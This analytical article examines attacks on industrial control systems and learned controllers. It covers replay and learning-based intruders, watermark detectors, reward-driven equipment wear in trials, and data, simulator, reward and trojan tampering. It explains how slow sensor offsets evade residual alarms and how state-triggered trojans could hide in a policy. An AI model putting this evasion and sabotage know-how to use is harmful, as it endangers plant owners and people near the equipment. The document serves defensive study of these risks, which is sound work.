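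In the simulations, an intruder who had listened for only 8 steps did better than one who replayed a 20-step recording. This is probably because looping such a short recording repeats the same few noise samples, whose variance is often noticeably wrong.

Khojasteh and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the intruder's chance of escaping detection, whatever learning method the intruder uses. The limit falls when the commands and readings reveal less about a. They therefore suggest adding a signal that obstructs learning. In simulation, random signals with 9 and 16 times the variance of the natural disturbances reduced the intruder's success. But they warn that strong noise can speed up learning by making the plant's response easier to see. In a plant with several variables, steady operation may never reveal all of the dynamics, and a watermark that disturbs the plant could expose more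 of them to the intruder.

Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020) calculated in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* how long a defender needs to detect fake readings. At each step, a defender who weighs the evidence continuously gains, on average, evidence equal to the squared error in the fake reading divided by twice the noise variance. If the intruder's estimate of a is wrong by 0.1 and the fake readings are about as large as the noise, their formula gives roughly 900 steps for the defender to be 95 per cent confident that the readings are fake. Halving the error increases this to about 3,600. The intruder has to listen longer to get a better estimate, and Rangi and colleagues prove that, for a given level of confidence, the listening time must grow in proportion to the time the intruder wants to stay hidden.

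Months of continuous deception would require a great deal of listening, but this gives defenders limited protection against slow damage, which can accumulate over short runs that require only short deceptions. Stuxnet's runs lasted minutes or hours, with weeks of genuine readings in between. A learned controller might also save the intruder most of the listening, because the simulator used to train it is already a model of the plant.

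### Adjusting the watermark to the risk

Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2026), in *DynaMark*, tried to reduce the drawbacks of watermarking by varying the watermark's strength. A policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the watermark's variance based on the latest measurement and the detector's current estimated probability of an attack. The reward penalises large watermarks and deviations from the machine's normal path, and is higher when the estimated probability is close to 0 or 1.

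They tested it on an emulator of a Siemens controller for machine tools, a simulated mass on a nonlinear spring, and a real stepper motor with firmware similar to that of a 3D printer. In each test, the intruder replayed normal measurements while reversing the sign of the commands. On the emulator, the replay began halfway through a 1,200-step run, and the false-alarm rate was 0.5 per cent. The first alarm came after one step in all 40 runs, and the estimated probability of an attack reached 95 per cent within 15 steps. On the real motor, this estimate reached 100 per cent within five samples, although the policy had trained only on an emulation.

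A rival method that assumed a single linear model of the motor did badly in emulation. It selected such a weak watermark that it raised almost no alarms.

Aftabi and colleagues also retrained the policy with parts of the reward missing:

| Terms in the reward | Average steps to first alarm | Share of steps with an alarm during the attack | Deviation from normal path without an attack (full reward = 1) |
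|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 69% | 1 |
| Watermark size only | 34 | 5% | 0.06 |
| Detector's confidence only | 0 | 99.8% | 99 |

DynaMark is itself a learned controller, and these variants show how strongly its behaviour depends on the reward. The second policy worked as trained but barely detected attacks. The third detected them immediately, but in normal operation it pushed the machine about a hundred times further off its path.

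The team did not measure wear, though they chose a penalty that favours occasional strong signals over constant weak ones partly to reduce it. This could be the wrong choice for metal fatigue, since under Miner's rule a few heavy cycles can do more damage than many light ones. The tests also used a crude intruder, who reversed every command and did not try to imitate the current watermark.

### False readings that steer the controller

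In the pressure attack at Natanz, false data kept the legitimate program from reacting while other code moved the valves. The intruders in the models above also override the commands and use false readings to hide what they are doing. But a working policy acts on the readings it receives, so an intruder who could change only those readings might still move the equipment.

*MDRC* (2026) examines this possibility in traffic-signal control. The intruder corrupts the observations to increase congestion or travel time, without touching the control logic, its parameters, the reward, the training data or the traffic signals. Some of the corruptions could pass for ordinary sensor noise.

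False readings can steer conventional controllers too, since even the simple loop on the water tank follows a faulty thermometer. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates a conventional controller on four connected water tanks, with false data on one sensor starting at 125 seconds. An optimised version of the controller made one of its two commands less sensitive to the false data but the other more sensitive.

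Steering the plant also does not automatically avoid the residual alarm. Replaying recorded readings unchanged would only make the controller repeat its old commands, which would leave the plant without feedback but would not push it towards a result the intruder had chosen. To steer the plant, the intruder has to alter the readings, and this may trigger the alarm.

A slow enough alteration can still go undetected. If an attacker lowers the tank's reading by 5 °C over 100 steps, each residual shifts by only 0.05 °C, which is small compared with random disturbances of 1 °C. The controller then holds the water at 75 °C. A watermark would not expose this, because the false readings are live readings plus an offset, so they still respond to the secret signal. The offset would be easier to detect in a tank that lost heat quickly, and a separate thermometer would reveal it in any tank. All of this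 applies to both conventional and learned controllers.

The effect of a falsified reading is harder for an engineer to foresee with a learned controller. In the simple loop, a low reading always leads to more heating, and the size of the error determines how much. The Darmstadt policy computes its settings from many inputs together, so a small error in one input might start an engine, while a larger error in another might change nothing. This makes the worst case harder for a defender to calculate. It also makes the attack harder to plan, unless the intruder has a copy of the policy to experiment on.

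Detection may also be harder with learned controllers, because the residual alarm needs a model of the plant and many of them have none. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes detection without a model as particularly challenging. Engineers can often supply a model separately, from the training simulator or from records of normal operation, as Aftabi and colleagues did. Watermarking is harder when a controller makes on-off decisions. The Darmstadt policy cannot start an engine by a small random amount, and random full starts would cause the wear that its reward penalises. The secret signal would have to be added at a lower level, in the control of the pumps and valves.

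### What the models leave out

Most of these results assume that the plant is linear and that its noise follows a known bell curve. Real plants usually behave like this only near one operating point, so the guarantees weaken during a start-up or a change of load. Khojasteh and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the plant perfectly. With an imperfect model, the residual contains the model's errors as well as noise, so engineers have to raise the threshold to avoid constant false alarms. DynaMark's spring and motor tests relax some of these assumptions, but on small systems. Liu and colleagues list real-world trials as future work.

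The usual measures of harm also ignore cumulative damage. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson, 2018) scales each critical quantity so that its safety limit is 1. It then measures an attack by the probability that some quantity exceeds 1, or by the largest value any quantity is expected to reach. If the probability is close to zero, the attack is classed as harmless. An intruder could therefore wear out a pressure vessel by repeatedly cycling it to just below its limit, and the vessel would still count as safe by both measures.

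The residual alarm also doesn't test whether the commands are good for the machine, only whether the readings fit them. If a misspecified controller wore out an engine by starting it too often, every reading would be true and every prediction could be accurate, so the alarm would not go off.

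## Trials in which optimising controllers wear out equipment

If an optimiser can damage a machine by running it in a way nobody designed, trials of learned controllers might show signs of it. Researchers have trained controllers for heating plants, heat pumps, wind farms, pumped-storage stations and batteries, and recorded some measure of wear as well as cost. Nearly all of these trials were simulated, and none ran a real machine until it broke.

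### Why policies trade wear away

Ordinary instruments can measure a boiler's fuel use from minute to minute but not the growth of a crack inside an engine, so a designer who wants to include wear in a reward needs a model of it. Jha, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, note that models of a component's remaining life are rarely available in a form that a controller can use. They avoided this problem by simulating a small electric motor whose shaft wore in proportion to its speed. At full voltage, the shaft reached its wear limit after 3.4 seconds. They then rewarded a learner for keeping the predicted remaining life on a schedule that ended at 9 seconds, and after about 1,500 practice runs it kept roughly to that schedule. So a learner can control how fast a part wears if its designer knows how the part wears and includes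 that in the reward, but few plant owners know this much about their own machines.

Wear also costs money long after the action that caused it. Holtorf and Shin (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, describe this problem for batteries used to trade on the electricity market. A trade earns money within minutes or hours, while the lost capacity costs money over years. Reinforcement learning works poorly with such a long delay because it relies on feedback soon after an action.

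Discounting further reduces the weight a controller gives to wear, because the damage comes later. Most reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and a step of 15 minutes, a penalty counts for 38 per cent of its value if it arrives a day later and about 0.1 per cent if it arrives a week later. A compressor failure in two years' time counts for practically nothing. Designers get round this by penalising wear as it happens, for example with a fixed penalty for each start.

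Designers who penalise a controller for wearing out equipment have to choose the size of the penalty. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) points out that the true cost of wearing a battery today is the revenue it will lose later, which depends on future electricity prices and how that battery ages. Nobody knows either in advance. Holtorf and Shin tested a wide range of fixed prices for lost capacity under two trading rules, and compared them with a method that recalculates the value of the remaining capacity as the battery ages. In simulations using French market data from 2022 onwards, their method earned over 25 per cent more than one fixed-price rule and over 10 per cent more than the other. The method also values the battery's charge, so part of this advantage may come from planning that charge better.

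Ignoring wear makes a controller look cheaper than it is. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025), operating costs appeared 34 per cent lower in summer and 32 per cent lower in winter when the calculation ignored battery degradation. A manager comparing controllers by running costs would probably pick the one that ignored wear.

A reward that measures only some kinds of wear can still let a controller damage equipment. Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to avoid deep charging cycles, and it reduced the damage from cycling. But the reward did not account for temperature, charging speed or the ageing of an idle battery. A policy could score well under such a reward while keeping a battery hot, which also shortens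 its life.

### The Darmstadt heating plant

The only wear figure from real machinery in these trials comes from the heating network at the Darmstadt research factory. The network must supply water at 70 °C during production and at 55 °C otherwise. The learned controller can turn the boiler and the two engines off individually or set each of them to one of two temperature setpoints. It can also charge, discharge or idle the heat store. It receives no forecasts of prices or demand.

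The costs in the reward include a credit for the electricity the engines generate. Lademann and colleagues weighted the penalties for starts, short runs and out-of-range temperatures against these costs, using the factory's existing rules as a reference. The software enforces the three-hour minimum run separately, regardless of the reward. The manufacturer specifies a mean runtime of at least three hours, and longer runs are better for the engine because they require fewer starts.

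The team compared the learned controller with the factory's rules over 90 simulated days and 3 days on the real plant:

| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Mean engine runtime (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
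| Total reward (closer to zero is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned controller cost less to run, kept the water closer to its target and scored 27 per cent better overall. It also cut the mean engine runtime by nearly three quarters, so the engine started about 3.5 times as often per hour of running. The average run ended only 1.4 hours after the software first allowed the engine to stop. This suggests that the three-hour block did more than the penalties to limit switching, although the team did not train a policy without the block.

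The designers' reward penalised every start, but the policy made the extra starts anyway because they earned more reward than the penalty took away. If the engine started too often, the designers had set the penalty too low. It is unclear whether it did, because a mean of 4.4 hours still meets the manufacturer's minimum, and Lademann and colleagues do not estimate how much each start shortens the engine's life.

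The controller never used the second engine and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, although nobody had designed it to run the plant this way. Lademann and colleagues give three probable reasons. Without forecasts, the policy could not anticipate good prices. The reward weights and the delay before savings appeared may have given it too little incentive to plan ahead, and the discount factor reduced the value of later savings further. The study's wear figure covers only the engines, so it would not show any extra wear on the valves and pumps around the store. It also does not show that the idle engine had no wear from starts. According to *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, the team has published monitoring data sampled every 60 seconds, which an engineer might be able to use to count each device's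 starts.

On the real plant, the effect on the engines almost disappeared. Mean runtimes were 11.2 hours under the rules and 10.8 under the learned controller, which also cost slightly more and let the water fall further below its target. Colder water may have kept the engine running for longer. But only about six runs of that length fit into 72 hours, so one more start would have changed the average noticeably. The trials also started at different storage temperatures.

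The simulator had matched the plant's energy totals to within 6 per cent, but the learned controller's mean runtime was more than twice as long on the real plant as in simulation. Conditions on those three days may explain some of the difference, since the runtime under the rules also changed. Even so, checking a simulator against energy bills doesn't show whether it predicts starts correctly.

### A price for each compressor start

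A heat pump's compressor wears mainly when it switches on and off. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, put a price on this. They divided the cost of a replacement compressor, about €2,000, by its rated life of about 150,000 starts, which gives €0.0133 per start. At each 15-minute step, their controller sets the compressor's output anywhere between zero and full power, and the reward is

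reward = −(discomfort + electricity cost + wear cost)

Discomfort is the number of degrees by which the room is too cold or too warm, multiplied by the time in hours. Electricity and wear are in euros, and all three terms have a weight of 1. Starts less than an hour apart incur a surcharge.

Ahmed and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on this same reward. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which the Darmstadt team also used. The other was soft actor–critic (SAC), which gives the learner a bonus for keeping its choices varied during training. Both trained for five million steps on a simple model of the house. Ahmed's team then tested them against the built-in controller of a more detailed emulator, over 14 days in the coldest part of winter and 14 days of typical heating weather.

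| | Starts per day, coldest period | Starts per day, typical period | Discomfort, coldest period (degree-hours) | Discomfort, typical period (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in controller | 1.07 | 1.50 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| PPO | 4.29 | 2.64 | 6.9 | 9.1 |

A policy can reduce the wear penalty in this reward to zero by leaving the compressor off or by keeping it running so that it never restarts. The discomfort term rules out leaving it off, because the house would freeze. SAC learned to keep the compressor running and vary its output continuously, as an engineer would with a variable-speed compressor.

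This success depends partly on how the reward defines a start. The compressor counted as running at any output above 0.1 per cent of full power, and SAC sometimes let the output fall almost that low. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a real variable-speed compressor needs at least 10 to 20 per cent to run stably. In the typical period, SAC's average output was 9.8 per cent. A real compressor would have had to stop and restart, causing wear that the reward did not include.

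PPO switched the compressor between off and full power, and started it two to four times as often as the built-in controller did. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm, which they think can mix the two extremes more easily than it can hold an output in between. Another possible explanation is the low weight given to starts. One degree-hour of discomfort counted as much as €1 of electricity or 75 starts, so PPO's extra starts in the coldest period counted only as much as about 4 cents of electricity a day.

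PPO may even have scored better. The study reports that the heat pump used about 3.5 kWh over 14 days in the coldest period, which is far too little to heat a house, so the energy and cost figures are probably per square metre of floor. For a house of 100 square metres, the three terms of the reward would then total a penalty of about 99 for the built-in controller, 102 for SAC and 71 for PPO, ignoring the surcharge. If so, PPO let the house get colder and started the heat pump more often because the electricity this saved counted for more in the reward.

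The same doubt applies to the study's claim that SAC's smoother running saves more than it costs. Ahmed and colleagues compare 20 cents of avoided wear with 10 cents of extra electricity. If the electricity figure is per square metre, the extra electricity for the 100-square-metre house would cost about €10, to avoid 20 cents of wear.

At PPO's rate of 4.29 starts a day, a compressor rated for 150,000 starts would take 96 years to use them up. Restarting soon after a stop may do more damage than an ordinary start, but there is no evidence in these figures that the policy would ruin the machine.

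### When the preference flips

Frequent starts matter more for a machine that is expensive or has a shorter rated life. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a compressor costs €6,000 and lasts for 100,000 starts, so each start uses up €0.06 of its value. It now starts 12 times a day. A learned controller increases this to 72 starts a day, which lets it follow electricity prices more closely and saves €2 a day.

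The 60 extra starts cost 60 × €0.06 = €3.60 in wear, so the owner loses €1.60 a day. At 12 starts a day, the compressor would last 100,000 / 12 = 8,333 days, or about 23 years. At 72 starts a day, it would last 1,389 days, or just under four years.

Whether the policy makes the change depends on the price of a start in its reward:

| Price per start in the reward | Charge for 60 extra starts | Change in daily score | Starts per day chosen |
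|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | +€2.00 | 72 |
| €0.0133 | €0.80 | +€1.20 | 72 |
| €0.03 | €1.80 | +€0.20 | 72 |
| €0.04 | €2.40 | −€0.40 | 12 |
| €0.06 | €3.60 | −€1.60 | 12 |

The optimal choice switches from 72 starts to 12 when the price per start reaches €2 / 60, or about €0.033. A designer who copied the €0.0133 from the heat-pump study would have included wear in the reward and still worn out the compressor in four years. Small pricing errors near the threshold have a large effect, since raising the price from €0.03 to €0.04 cuts the number of starts by a factor of six. A real policy could also choose a number of starts between 12 and 72, so its behaviour might change more gradually.

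Each of these compressor starts is a permitted command. With one start every 20 minutes, the compressor's temperature and current can stay within their limits while the electricity bill falls. The damage comes from the number of starts, as it did for the shaft under Miner's rule, so a simple counter would reveal it.

Rapid wear can sometimes benefit the owner, however. If electricity prices became more volatile and the extra starts saved €4 a day, the policy would flip at €0.067 per start instead. A policy with the correct price of €0.06 would then choose 72 starts, and the owner would gain 40 cents a day despite buying a new compressor every four years. An investigator who found the worn-out machine would need to know the prices and the reward to tell whether the controller had lost the owner money.

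### Comparisons with and without a wear penalty

Neither the Darmstadt team nor Ahmed and colleagues trained a policy without the wear penalty, so their results do not show how much difference the penalty made. Two simulation studies come closer to testing this.

The first trial concerns wind farms. A turbine that faces the wind directly leaves a wake of slow, turbulent air for the turbines behind it. If it turns slightly aside, it produces less power but pushes the wake away from the others, and the farm's total output can rise. Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained policies to do this for three simulated turbines. Each policy could turn its turbine up to 30 degrees either way and chose a new action every 10 seconds.

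When the reward counted only power, the farm produced more of it than when every turbine faced the wind. But the repeated bending that fatigues blade roots generally increased on the turbine behind the leading one. The team then added a penalty that applied when the highest load in the farm rose more than 10, 20 or 30 per cent above its level under ordinary control. The policies trained with the 20 and 30 per cent limits reduced the increase in load. With the 10 per cent limit, the load stayed close to the limit and exceeded it in a test with wind that was not included in training. Such a penalty does not rule out high loads, because enough extra power can still outweigh it.

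The load figures may also miss damage from turning a turbine back and forth within 10 minutes, because they come from a neural network that works with 10-minute averages. Åstrand and colleagues suggest checking the policies with rainflow counting, a standard way to pick out individual load cycles from an irregular record. They tested only one set of policies for each limit, in a single 50-minute simulated wind record.

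Other wind-farm researchers already account for this trade-off. *WFCRL* (2025), a set of standard test problems, includes a load penalty to discourage policies that damage turbines. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026), which reports wind-tunnel tests, lets the user choose how heavily to weigh turning the turbines against the power gained.

The second comparison is from pumped storage, where a station pumps water uphill when electricity is plentiful and later lets it run down through turbines. Kwon, Park and Kim (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a pump that had to draw an agreed average power in each five-minute period. Their baseline controller ran the pump at a fixed speed and adjusted the flow with movable vanes. They then trained two policies to make small corrections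 to the baseline control. One was rewarded only for meeting the agreed power smoothly and without needless changes of speed. The other's reward also included a degradation index, which adds up fluctuations in power, movements of the vanes and time spent away from the pump's most efficient operating point.

In ordinary operation, the index was 0.0134 for the baseline, 0.0157 for the policy rewarded only for tracking and 0.0036 for the one that accounted for degradation. Under more demanding schedules, the figures were 0.0156, 0.0188 and 0.0068. The tracking policy raised the index by about a fifth over the baseline, even though its reward discouraged abrupt commands.

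The increase in the index came mainly from power fluctuations and vane movements, as inefficient running contributed about the same under the tracking policy as under the baseline. In ordinary operation, the combined contribution of fluctuations and vane movements rose by 75 per cent, from 0.0032 to 0.0056. Under the demanding schedules, this extra activity cut the average error in power from 1.16 to 0.29 megawatts. In ordinary operation, the error rose slightly, from 0.19 to 0.22 megawatts, so the policy added wear without improving tracking.

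These numbers need some caution because the two policies differed in other reward weights, and only the tracking policy could move the vanes. In the study's sensitivity tests, the degradation-aware policy was only about 20 per cent below both the baseline and the tracking policy in ordinary operation, not 73 and 77 per cent below. If the smaller figures are right, the tracking policy was hardly worse than the baseline except under demanding schedules. The index adds up likely causes of wear with weights the researchers chose, so it does not measure how much metal a real pump would lose.

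### Indifference to damage and the search for it

The policies in these trials added wear because it came with something their reward counted, or because too little in the reward discouraged it. This is indifference to damage, and it differs from a search for damage. A simple reward makes the difference exact:

reward = gain − p × wear

If the wear penalty p equals the true cost of wear, the policy balances wear against performance as the plant's owner would. If p is zero, the policy takes no account of wear, and if p is positive but too small, it allows too much. Wear itself raises the score only if p is negative, and optimisation then favours the most damaging commands it can find.

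In the compressor example, suppose that going from 72 to 144 starts a day saves no more electricity. Any penalty per start, however small, then keeps the policy from going beyond 72. With no penalty, 72 and 144 score the same. If each start is rewarded, the policy goes to 144 and on to as many as the equipment allows. The damage done by a policy whose objective ignores wear therefore depends mostly on how much the policy gains by wearing the machine.

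The wind-farm results are consistent with indifference to wear. The policy rewarded only for power increased the blade loads on one turbine but reduced them on the leading turbine, which would be unexpected if it had been trained to cause damage. The pumped-storage results show that indifference can also cause wear with no benefit, because a small penalty for moving the vanes does little to discourage unnecessary movement.

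Jha and colleagues' motor is a borderline case. Their reward penalises the squared difference between the shaft's predicted remaining life and its scheduled remaining life, so a shaft predicted to last too long is penalised as much as one predicted to fail equally early. This makes sense for a part that maintenance staff will replace on a fixed date, but it also rewards the policy for adding wear when the shaft is predicted to outlast the schedule.

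Optimisers can take extreme actions when those actions earn a reward. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a heating and cooling controller whose designers chose not to reward low energy use by itself, because keeping a valve permanently closed would have earned the reward. A reward for damage might lead to similarly extreme behaviour, but none of the trials described here included one.

The trials therefore provide no evidence that a learned controller would single out a particular component to destroy, or that it would conceal damage. The policies could not change any sensor reading, and a policy that isn't penalised for wear gains nothing by hiding it. The closest case to concealment was SAC's almost idle compressor, which counted as running and so avoided the penalty for a start. The reward therefore did not accurately reflect wear, but the compressor's output was recorded and could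 be checked.

The simulations by Ahmed and colleagues showed no sudden equipment failures because their model cannot represent them. The model on which they trained their policies predicts the temperature of a house and the power its heat pump draws, but not damage to the equipment. If a sequence of commands would shatter a real compressor, the policy would receive no penalty for it in training, and a test on a similar model would also miss it. These simulations therefore cannot show whether the policies could cause a sudden failure.

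Trials on real equipment could correct this, but they have been short. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, counted only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed tests of reinforcement learning for home heating and cooling, across four studies. In their own month-long trial in an occupied house in Indiana, they compared energy use and comfort. In 43 days, the compressor in the invented example would use up about 3 per cent of its life at 72 starts a day and 0.5 per cent at 12. A mechanic who opened it up might not see the difference in wear, but a start counter would have shown the difference in starts on the first day.

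## Studies of tampering with learned controllers

The controllers in those trials added wear even though nobody had tampered with them. An intruder who wanted to cause damage could tamper with a learned controller's training data, simulator, reward, stored policy or live readings. Changes to the stored policy or live readings can take effect immediately, while the others have no effect until the owner next trains the policy.

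### Training data

Spirito and Lamb (2023), in *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, tested machine-learning models of the kind that might one day run a nuclear reactor. Their testbed connected a simulated pressurised water reactor to a real PLC. One model monitored 70 plant variables for malfunctions, a second assessed whether a steam generator was running steadily, and a third forecast that generator's flows and levels. They left out a planned fourth model that would have chosen control actions, so they predicted how the reactor would respond to an attack but did not test it.

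The researchers built each of the three models twice, once by hand and once with software that automates the design. They then attacked each of the six in three ways, through the training data, the live data and the stored model, for a total of 18 attacks. They assumed that the intruder fully understood the system and had physical access to its network during an outage.

In the altered training data, the flow of feedwater into the steam generator stayed at its highest recorded value throughout. After retraining, the malfunction detector and the steady-state model worked almost as well as before, but the forecasts of the generator's total flow were badly wrong. The table shows the mean absolute error of the forecasts, where only the relative sizes matter:

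| Data used for the check | Built by hand, before | Built by hand, after | Automated, before | Automated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.060 | about 0.14 | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| Running simulator, steady power | 0.20 | below 3.25 | 0.017 | 3.25 |
| Running simulator, changing power | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.014 | 7.2 |

An owner who checked the retrained models only against the training data would have seen fairly small errors, because that data contained the same false values. The errors were about 35 to 75 times as large while the reactor was changing power.

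The same alteration made the model built by hand predict too little flow and the automated one predict 210 kilograms per second too much. A controller acting on these forecasts might have overfilled the steam generator in one case and let it run dry in the other. This suggests that an intruder can easily spoil a model through its training data but may struggle to make it cause a particular kind of harm.

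Spirito and Lamb expected relief valves and injection systems to compensate. They thought the most likely outcome was a shutdown followed by an investigation, and that serious harm would require a separate attack on the safety systems. Their assessment is reassuring about crude tampering, but they did not test a slight alteration that kept the plant within its limits. They also measured forecasting errors, not equipment wear.

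### The simulator

Many learned controllers, including the Darmstadt one, train mainly in a simulator, so an intruder might corrupt the simulator instead. There is a precedent for sabotaging simulations, though not for sabotaging a controller through one. The report *fast16* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes malware whose core components date from 2005. The malware altered high-precision calculation software in a computer's memory so that it produced wrong results. It also spread by itself, apparently so that every computer in a facility would make equivalent errors. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would therefore not have detected the error.

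Symantec's *Fast16* identifies two of the targeted programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate impacts and explosions. According to Help Net Security's August 2026 article *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, one of the malware's three mechanisms distorted only simulations in which a material reached the densities found in a nuclear implosion. Other simulations could have come out correct, which would have made the software seem trustworthy.

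We infer that somebody could corrupt a controller's training in this way. For example, if a simulator understated the heat that builds up during a restart, a policy might learn to restart a machine too often. The owner would see a good score and an exact match with the approved file, because the fault would have entered before approval.

Comparing the simulator with the plant might not expose the fault either. The Darmstadt simulator, which nobody had tampered with, passed such a comparison on energy use but gave much shorter engine runs than the real plant. Weapons designers can rarely test the real object, but a plant runs every day, so an error that affects ordinary operation should eventually show up in the owner's records. An error confined to rare conditions could go unnoticed much longer.

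### The reward

Changing a reward can transform a policy's behaviour, as DynaMark's retrained variants and the invented compressor example showed. If an intruder altered the reward, training would run without errors and the owner's electricity bill might well fall. The only trace might be one changed number in a settings file. To spot the change, someone would have to know what the number should be, and designers often choose reward weights by trial and error.

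An attacker may be able to work out the reward even if that file is kept secret. In *On Deep Reinforcement Learning Security for Industrial Internet of Things*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021; not the Liu who studied watermarks) trained a controller for a simulated industrial system and studied one attack during training and another afterwards. In the second, a simulated adversary observed the trained controller, estimated a reward that would explain its behaviour, and used the estimate to attack it. The attacks succeeded more often as the control model became more accurate, possibly because a well-trained controller pursues its reward more consistently and so reveals more about it. The team discusses a trade-off between performance and security. The simulation is early evidence that learned controllers can be attacked through their objectives, but it does not show what such an attack would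 do to machinery.

### The stored policy and the live readings

A trained policy is usually a file of thousands or millions of numbers. If an intruder altered some of them, the operators' screens would look normal, but the file would no longer match a saved copy.

On a scale of low, medium and high, Spirito and Lamb rated attacks on stored models as the least risky of the three types they tried, because such attacks require specialist knowledge and retraining tends to overwrite the changes. The second reason does not apply to a policy that its owner trains once and then runs for years. They also judged impact by the loss of accuracy, but an alteration that affected only a rare operating state would hardly reduce accuracy.

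They considered attacks on live data the most serious, because the tools are easy to obtain. A false reading of a feedwater valve's position could cause the system to shut down the reactor unnecessarily. The owner would certainly notice the shutdown, so this would be a poor way to cause slow damage.

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes 2017 experiments on two testbeds with conventional controllers. Researchers trained a model to produce false sensor readings that a detector would accept as normal. On one testbed, the false readings changed the quality of treated water. On the other, they led the controller to raise the pressure in a gas pipeline beyond safe limits without triggering an alarm from the intrusion detection system.

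Cary and Cebul point out two constraints on this method. A more sensitive detector, or a plant that normally ran further from its limits, might have prevented the attack. The damage was also restricted to equipment run by the one PLC that received the false data, and coordinating several such attacks would be hard to hide. A learned controller that coordinates a whole site could weaken the second constraint, since false data sent to it might affect every device it commands, depending on how much authority the owner has given it.

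More recent tests have come closer to real equipment or to learned controllers. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) report that an attacker's own policy, trained to wear out equipment and avoid detection, succeeded on an industrial testbed. The 2026 study of traffic signals attacked a learned controller through its readings, but the harm was congestion. None of these studies measured wear on a real machine run by a learned controller that somebody had altered.

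### Harm that depends on the operating state

Stuxnet's pressure attack began only under conditions that its makers had written into the code, such as a cascade having run for more than 35 days. Once analysts had a copy, they could read the code to work out when the attack would begin.

A learned policy chooses its actions according to the state of the plant. The Darmstadt controller, for example, acts differently when the heat store is full and electricity is expensive than when the store is cold. If tampering made such a policy respond harmfully to one combination of readings, that response would come from the same parameters as all its others, so an analyst would find no separate piece of code to read. To discover it, a tester would have to give the policy many different readings and examine its responses. Even at Darmstadt, temperatures, prices and demands can combine in far too many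 ways to test them all.

Spirito and Lamb call this possibility a trojan. Altered training data could teach a model to respond wrongly to a particular sequence of power changes while otherwise behaving normally. They present this as hypothetical and leave it to future research, and their own test used a constant false value with no trigger. A policy's actions depend on the state by definition. One can infer from their work, although they did not demonstrate it, that an intruder could add a response that damages machinery and still passes the owner's tests.

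Such a response would also have limits that Stuxnet did not. A policy can react only to what it observes, so one that has no memory and receives the current temperatures and prices cannot wait for 35 days of steady running unless another input records the running time. It also cannot falsify the readings on the operators' screens, so any extra activity would appear in the plant's logs.

How often the state occurs matters as well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engine normally starts twice a day. An altered policy raises this to eight, the most that a three-hour minimum run allows, but only on days when a certain combination of demand and price occurs. If these days fall at random, the results over a 30-day month are:

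| Share of days with the harmful response | Extra starts per month | Increase in starts | Chance that a three-day trial misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 6 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 18 | 30% | 73% |
| 1 in 3 | 60 | 100% | 30% |

The response that is hardest to catch in a trial does little harm, and the one that doubles the engine's starts would probably appear within three days. Stuxnet's makers faced the same conflict between stealth and damage when they added conditions to the pressure attack. The conflict would matter less to an intruder if a single episode did serious damage, as a rotor crash does, because the state would then need to occur only once.

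A longer trial, such as a 90-day simulation like the one in Darmstadt, would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 1-in-30 days. But the simulator would have to reproduce that combination of conditions, and somebody would have to examine individual days, because a monthly average would show only a 10 per cent rise.

### Is plant knowledge still a barrier?

An intruder who wants to damage a machine has to find the controller that runs it and know which commands will harm it. To damage it slowly, the intruder also has to know what the operators will overlook. Stuxnet's makers apparently needed a working test cascade to learn this. Help Net Security argues that the need for such knowledge is still the main reason attacks rarely destroy equipment. It draws on a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second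 quarter of 2026.

Its best example is an Israeli food producer. An intruder changed valve settings in the refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and ruined them. The damage was fast and obvious, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending the commands was easy, but the intruder had to know that they would wreck a compressor. That took general knowledge of refrigeration rather than knowledge of one unique plant, so the case also supports Langner's view that many more people could carry out crude attacks on common equipment than could have carried out Stuxnet.

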